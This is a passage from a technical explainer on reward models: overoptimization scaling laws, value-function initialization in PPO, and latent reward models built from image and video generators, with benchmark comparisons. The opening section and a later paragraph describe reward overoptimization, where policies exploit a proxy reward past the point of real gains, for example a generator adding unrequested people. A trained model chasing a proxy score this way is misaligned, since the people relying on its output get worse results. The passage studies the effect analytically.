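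where KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constant α was about the same for reward models of every size, but β_d (unrelated to the penalty β) was smaller for larger ones. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β_d − 1, with a gold score of β_d·d. With α at 1 and β_d at 0.5, the policy peaks at a KL of 7.4 with a score of 1.36. Lowering β_d to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL of 20 and a score of 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model therefore allows much more optimisation before quality starts to fall.

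"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward models. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a better position, but it did not overoptimise sooner. This agrees with OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT that a reward model need not be as large as its policy. However, all the networks came from the GPT-3 family, including the gold reward model that defined true quality, so the experiment could not detect errors they shared.

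### Starting the value function from the reward model

PPO needs one more network, the value function. After each token, it predicts the reward that the finished response will receive, which lets PPO credit individual tokens when the reward model scores only the whole response. A token's advantage is how much better the result was than predicted, and PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely.

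The value function in PPO also reads text and outputs a number, so developers often initialize it from the reward model. Huang and colleagues did this, explaining that a value function with some prior knowledge can greatly improve the first updates to the policy and reduce its drift. A reward model that doesn't suit the policy could therefore also supply a poor value function.

The two tasks differ, though, because a reward model's scores before the end marker are not predictions of the final reward. In the summary by Huang and colleagues that ended with a reward of 0.65, the score was −4.99 at the second token and 0.24 at the question mark. If PPO used these scores as predictions and subtracted them from the final reward, the second token would have an advantage of 5.64 and the question mark 0.41, so the second token would get about fourteen times the credit only because it came earlier.

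Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat policy with the value function copied from either the reward model or the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model with a randomly initialised head. The two runs differed only early in training and converged to similar results. Pretraining the value function before updating the policy made training steadier, and they recommend it instead of gradually increasing the learning rate. The policy's starting point mattered far more, since PPO failed when the policy had not gone through supervised fine-tuning.

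Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) got a different result with long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve competition maths problems using long chains of thought. They initialised the value function from a reward model and used a program to check the answers. The policy's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced this to inflated advantages for early tokens, which arose because the value function gave those positions low scores.

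Their remedy was to freeze the policy, have it write responses, and train the value function on the resulting rewards before PPO began. They also changed how PPO computes the targets for the value function. The usual calculation discounts the final reward by a factor λ, normally 0.95, for every token between it and the token in question. Over 100 tokens, 0.6% of the signal is left. With λ at 1 for the value function, the whole reward reaches every token. On AIME, a US maths competition, the share of problems solved in a single attempt was:

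| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| PPO, value function from the reward model | 5.6% |
| The same, with the value function pretrained | 29.4% |
| The same, with λ also set to 1 for the value function | 41.9% |
| GRPO, which has no value function | 35.8% |

The discount may explain why Zheng and colleagues saw no lasting difference. In a short reply, the final reward reaches most tokens and quickly corrects errors in the initial value function. In a chain of thought thousands of tokens long, the targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of the value function's own predictions, so its initial errors persist. Yuan and colleagues also took their reward from a checking program, which made a value function copied from a reward model less suitable than in ordinary RLHF. They did not test one copied from the SFT model without pretraining, so their experiment doesn't show that the reward model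 was a worse starting point than the SFT model.

*VAPO* (2025), on reinforcement learning for long reasoning, gives the same diagnosis and uses the same pretraining. But *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper behind the Tulu checkpoints, reports the opposite for school maths problems with checkable answers, where a value function started from a general reward model gave the highest test score. Solutions to these problems are short, so the result fits the explanation based on length.

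More recent work emphasizes pretraining more than the choice of network to copy. The value function in *Le Critique* (2026) starts as a copy of the policy with a random head and is pretrained for only 20 steps. It still did better than using the average reward as the prediction, provided it could read useful information hidden from the policy. The paper suggests longer pretraining on responses from several policies, so that the value function stays accurate as the policy changes. In image generation, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) also found that briefly pretraining the value function improved the final result.

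## Reward models made from image and video generators

Developers can also build reward models from image and video generators by replacing the output layers with a new head, as they do with text models. The main alternative is to start from a vision-language model, which learns from images together with text. Reward models built from vision-language models normally need a finished image, while a generator's network can also process a half-finished one.

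### How a diffusion model makes an image

Diffusion models, and the closely related flow-matching models, generate images by removing noise step by step. They usually work on a latent, a compressed array of numbers that an autoencoder computes from an image and can decode back into one. For flow matching, training mixes a clean latent x₀ with random noise ε:

$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

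Here t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the text prompt, and learns to predict the direction from image to noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of perhaps 20 to 40 steps. Because training covers every noise level, the network learns to detect layout and content even in a very noisy latent. A reward head can therefore use the network's hidden states from any step.

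The early steps of generation largely settle an image's layout, so a reward at that stage is useful. An ordinary reward model can score an early step only after the generator predicts the finished latent and the autoencoder decodes it. Early predictions are blurry, unlike the sharp images the reward model was trained on.

### Converting Stable Diffusion

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces the latent reward model, LRM. The team built one version from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and another from the larger SDXL. Both generators use a UNet, a network that shrinks the latent through several "down" blocks to a middle block and then expands it again. LRM takes its visual features from the down blocks and the middle block. It computes a score as follows:

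1. The UNet processes the noisy latent and the prompt. Averaging each block's features over all positions in the image gives one vector per block.
2. A second pass with an empty prompt gives another middle-block vector, v₀. LRM replaces the original vector v with v + 6.5(v − v₀), which exaggerates the prompt's effect.
3. A projection layer combines the block vectors into one image vector. Another projects the text encoder's last token to a text vector of the same length.
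4. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, multiplied by a factor that starts at about 14.3.

Two images with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 would initially score 4.29 and 3.57, so the Bradley-Terry formula would give the first a 67% chance of being preferred. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss and updates the UNet, the text encoder and the new layers, while the autoencoder stays frozen.

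LRM's training comparisons came from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of human choices between two images for the same prompt. People judged clean images, but noise can change which image is better. If the winner had finer detail but matched the prompt less well, noise could hide the detail and make the loser the better image. Of the 511,840 pairs with a winner, the team therefore kept only the 168,539 in which two vision-language models scored the winner as matching the prompt at least as well as the loser, and the winner's aesthetic score was not much worse.

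### Converting a video generator

Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, used the first eight of 40 transformer blocks from Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. These blocks produce a hidden state h_i for each small patch of the video in space and time. To turn a variable number of hidden states into one vector, the reward model, PAVRM, uses a learned query q:

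$$z = q + \sum_i a_i\, W_V h_i, \qquad a_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q \cdot W_K h_i}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

W_K and W_V are learned matrices, and D is the length of a hidden state. The weights a_i let the reward model count informative patches, such as those showing a deformed hand, more heavily than others. A three-layer network then turns z into a score.

For training data, the team had Wan2.1 generate videos from the first frames and captions of real portrait videos. Annotators rated physical plausibility and bodily deformities, and the team kept about 24,000 videos that were good on both counts or bad on both. It then added noise at random levels and trained the blocks and head to predict "good" or "bad". In a separate test, a Bradley-Terry loss on randomly matched good and bad videos gave 79.9% accuracy, against 80.1% for predicting the labels.

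A small head on the generator's frozen features reached 78.8% accuracy, whether the features came from after block 8 or after block 40. Fine-tuning the blocks raised average accuracy to 84.2% with 8 blocks, 85.5% with 16 and 83.3% with 40. Using more blocks brought no clear gain, since each figure has a standard error of nearly two points on about 400 test videos.

### Teaching the reward model to be less certain

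PAVRM gives a noisy latent the same label as the finished video. *LatSearch* (2026) instead scales the finished video's reward by how closely the partial latent resembles the final one. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, keep the original label but make the predicted preference less certain as noise increases. Their reward model, DiNa-LRM, uses

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(y_c) - r(y_r)}{\sqrt{2\,(2t^2 + 0.01)}}\right)$$

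where y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected images with the same noise added, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reward gap of 0.5 gives a predicted preference of 98% at t = 0.1 but only 62% at t = 0.8.

DiNa-LRM starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2 billion parameters, and reads features after blocks 4, 8 and 12. It was trained with LoRA on about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3, a dataset of image preferences. To score a finished image, the model first adds noise at t = 0.4, because accuracy peaks at intermediate noise levels.

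Training with noise also helped with unfamiliar images. With a fixed uncertainty, a version trained only on clean images correctly ranked 74.4% of HPDv3 pairs but 59.2% of pairs from another dataset, HPDv2. Training at random noise levels raised HPDv3 accuracy only slightly, to 75.1%, but raised HPDv2 accuracy to 78.7%. Tying the uncertainty to the noise level raised HPDv2 accuracy further, to 82.1%.

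### Accuracy on finished images

Liu and colleagues compared reward models on four test sets of human preferences. The table gives the percentage of pairs each ranked correctly:

| Reward model | Backbone | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7B | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 |
| UnifiedReward | LLaVA-OneVision, 7B | 63.8 | 83.1 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
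| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.6 | 82.6 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| DiNa-LRM, one noise level | Stable Diffusion 3.5, 2B | 60.3 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | Stable Diffusion 3.5, 2B | 61.8 | 84.3 | 74.9 | 69.0 | 72.5 |
| LRM | SDXL | 60.4 | 71.2 | 53.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 |

HPSv3, built on a vision-language model, has the highest average. It leads single-level DiNa-LRM by only a point on HPDv3, the source of DiNa-LRM's training data, but by 2.5 to 6.7 points on the other tests. This may be because vision-language features generalise better, but HPSv3 also has more than three times as many parameters, and the two models' training data differed.

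LRM's low average is weak evidence about diffusion backbones in general. Liu and colleagues raised the average from 61.7% to 71.6% with the same generator, SDXL, by using different comparisons, a different loss and a different head. LRM did much better on Pick-a-Pic itself, where its SDXL version reached 69.3%, compared with 71.9% for PickScore, a CLIP model fine-tuned for image preferences.

Larger generators did not make better reward models. FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion parameters, averaged 69.9%, slightly below the 2-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not search thoroughly for the best layers in the larger networks, so these might do better with a fuller search. By contrast, they note that vision-language reward models became markedly more accurate with size in other work.

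Video results seem to favour the reward model built from a generator, but the comparison is uneven. PAVRM averaged 84.2% accuracy across noise levels, against 78.8% for VideoAlign, which is built on a vision-language model. PAVRM was trained on thousands of videos made by the same generator and labelled by the same rules as the test videos. VideoAlign was not, although Mi and colleagues chose its cutoff between good and bad to maximise its test accuracy. A fair comparison would fine-tune both on the same labels.

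### Accuracy on noisy images

PAVRM's accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 85.0% in all five noise bands, from nearly clean to nearly pure noise. Image reward models lose more accuracy as noise increases. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested them at t = 0.8 on the same four image benchmarks. LRM on SDXL averaged 58.0%, and a version of DiNa-LRM on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium averaged 66.5%.

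The paper's own design averaged 68.3% accuracy. It adds 32 learned vectors, called registers, to a frozen generator. As the registers pass through the generator's blocks, they collect information from its hidden states. No information flows from the registers back to the generator's own tokens, so its output does not change. Without the registers, accuracy fell to 64.3%.

This is only 1.8 points below HPSv2's accuracy on clean images. But the registers learned from the rankings of existing reward models built on vision-language backbones, so part of their accuracy comes from those models. Feng and colleagues also didn't test any vision-language reward model on the noisy images. Mi and colleagues tested VideoAlign on noisy videos by first predicting and decoding the finished version. They found that its scores fluctuated widely between noise levels, but did not report its accuracy on these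 videos. None of these papers compares the ranking accuracy of a generator with that of a vision-language model trained on equally noisy images.

Noise can help a reward model judge another generator's output. On videos from HunyuanVideo and Veo 3, PAVRM's accuracy rose from 70% at the lowest noise levels to 81% at the highest. Mi and colleagues suggest that nearly clean latents contain textures specific to each generator, while noise leaves mainly the larger structures, in which deformed bodies are still visible.

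### Training cost and the resulting generators

The LRM team used its reward model to choose better and worse noisy latents at each step, then trained the generator on these pairs with a DPO-style loss. The closest rival, SPO, does the same with a reward model based on PickScore. Diffusion-DPO trains directly on human comparisons. For SDXL, the results were:

| Method | GPU-hours, including any reward model | PickScore | GenEval |
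|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | none | 21.65 | 49.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 2,560 | 22.22 | 57.8 |
| SPO, PickScore-based reward | 234 | 22.70 | 50.5 |
| LPO, LRM reward | 92 | 22.86 | 59.3 |

LRM's advantage seems to depend heavily on the early, noisy steps, which SPO leaves out. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, LPO reached a PickScore of only 21.02 when restricted to roughly the same steps as SPO, which scored 21.22. Training on just the noisiest quarter of the steps raised LPO's score to 21.54. Early steps don't explain the whole difference, though, because even the restricted version beat SPO 44.9 to 40.5 on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the objects, numbers and colours in the prompt.

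For video, Mi and colleagues trained Wan2.1 by passing PAVRM's gradient back through one randomly chosen denoising step. Each update took 51 seconds for all 81 frames. Another method, which decoded the video and scored it with PickScore, ran out of memory on all frames and took 72 seconds with only the first. After PAVRM training, 68% of the generator's test videos were visibly dynamic, compared with 22% before training and 38% with the PickScore method. The PAVRM-trained generator also scored higher on human anatomy, at 94.7 against 91.7. But a reward based on one frame cannot assess movement, so the comparison was a weak test of vision-language rewards.

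Liu and colleagues compared DiNa-LRM with a stronger baseline, HPSv3, by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against each reward with the same algorithm and settings. DiNa-LRM halved peak memory and cut the computation for the reward by 71%. PickScore, which neither run used as a reward, also rose faster with DiNa-LRM. However, the two rewards may have different scales, so the same settings may not suit both equally well, and the runs lasted only 150 steps.

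Longer training led to overoptimisation. In a separate reinforcement learning run, the generator began adding unrequested people and drifting towards an anime style. *CoRe* (2026) addresses overoptimisation in video by updating the reward model during generator training, using real and generated latents at matching noise levels.

Feng and colleagues used their registers' gradients as training targets at each step. This matched the HPSv3 score of Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with 14 to 33 times fewer GPU-hours. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the final score was 11.6, compared with 10.3 for Flow-GRPO, and the two methods were about equal on a separate measure of visual quality. The registers had learned to reproduce rankings from the HPS family of reward models, so the HPSv3 score isn't an independent measure of quality.

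Vision-language rewards remain easier to reuse because they score images, and any generator's output can be decoded into an image. A latent reward model works only with generators that share its autoencoder. LRM trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same autoencoder, from 48.6 to 56.0. It lowered the score of SDXL, which has a different autoencoder, from 49.4 to 40.9.

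A vision-language model can also provide a reward without any preference training. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) prompts a frozen vision-language model with yes-or-no questions about a video and uses the difference between the "yes" and "no" token scores as the reward. The gradient passes through the decoder and the last few denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that large decoders and vision-language rewards can exceed GPU memory without special engineering.

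### Whether the generator's weights are responsible

None of the four studies that turn a generator into a reward model trains the same architecture from random weights or from a different kind of pretraining, so they can't isolate what generative pretraining contributes. The best indirect evidence comes from frozen backbones. DiNa-LRM averaged 70.3% with only its head trained, 1.2 points less than with LoRA, so the generator's features already contained most of the information it needed.

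Some of that information may come from other pretraining. The SDXL version of LRM uses a text encoder from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, so part of its backbone comes from a vision-language model. Replacing only the image network's weights with random ones would separate the two contributions.

Reward models without a generator's weights can also save memory and time by scoring latents without decoding them. *DOLLAR* (2024) trained small convolutional networks to reproduce HPSv2 and PickScore rewards from latents, which took only 2,000 to 3,000 training iterations. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) uses a purpose-built six-layer transformer for images. Both score finished latents, where a generator's training on noisy latents matters least. An experiment could measure what the generator's weights add by training one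 of these networks, the original DiNa-LRM and a randomly initialised DiNa-LRM on the same HPDv3 comparisons, then testing all three at several noise levels.
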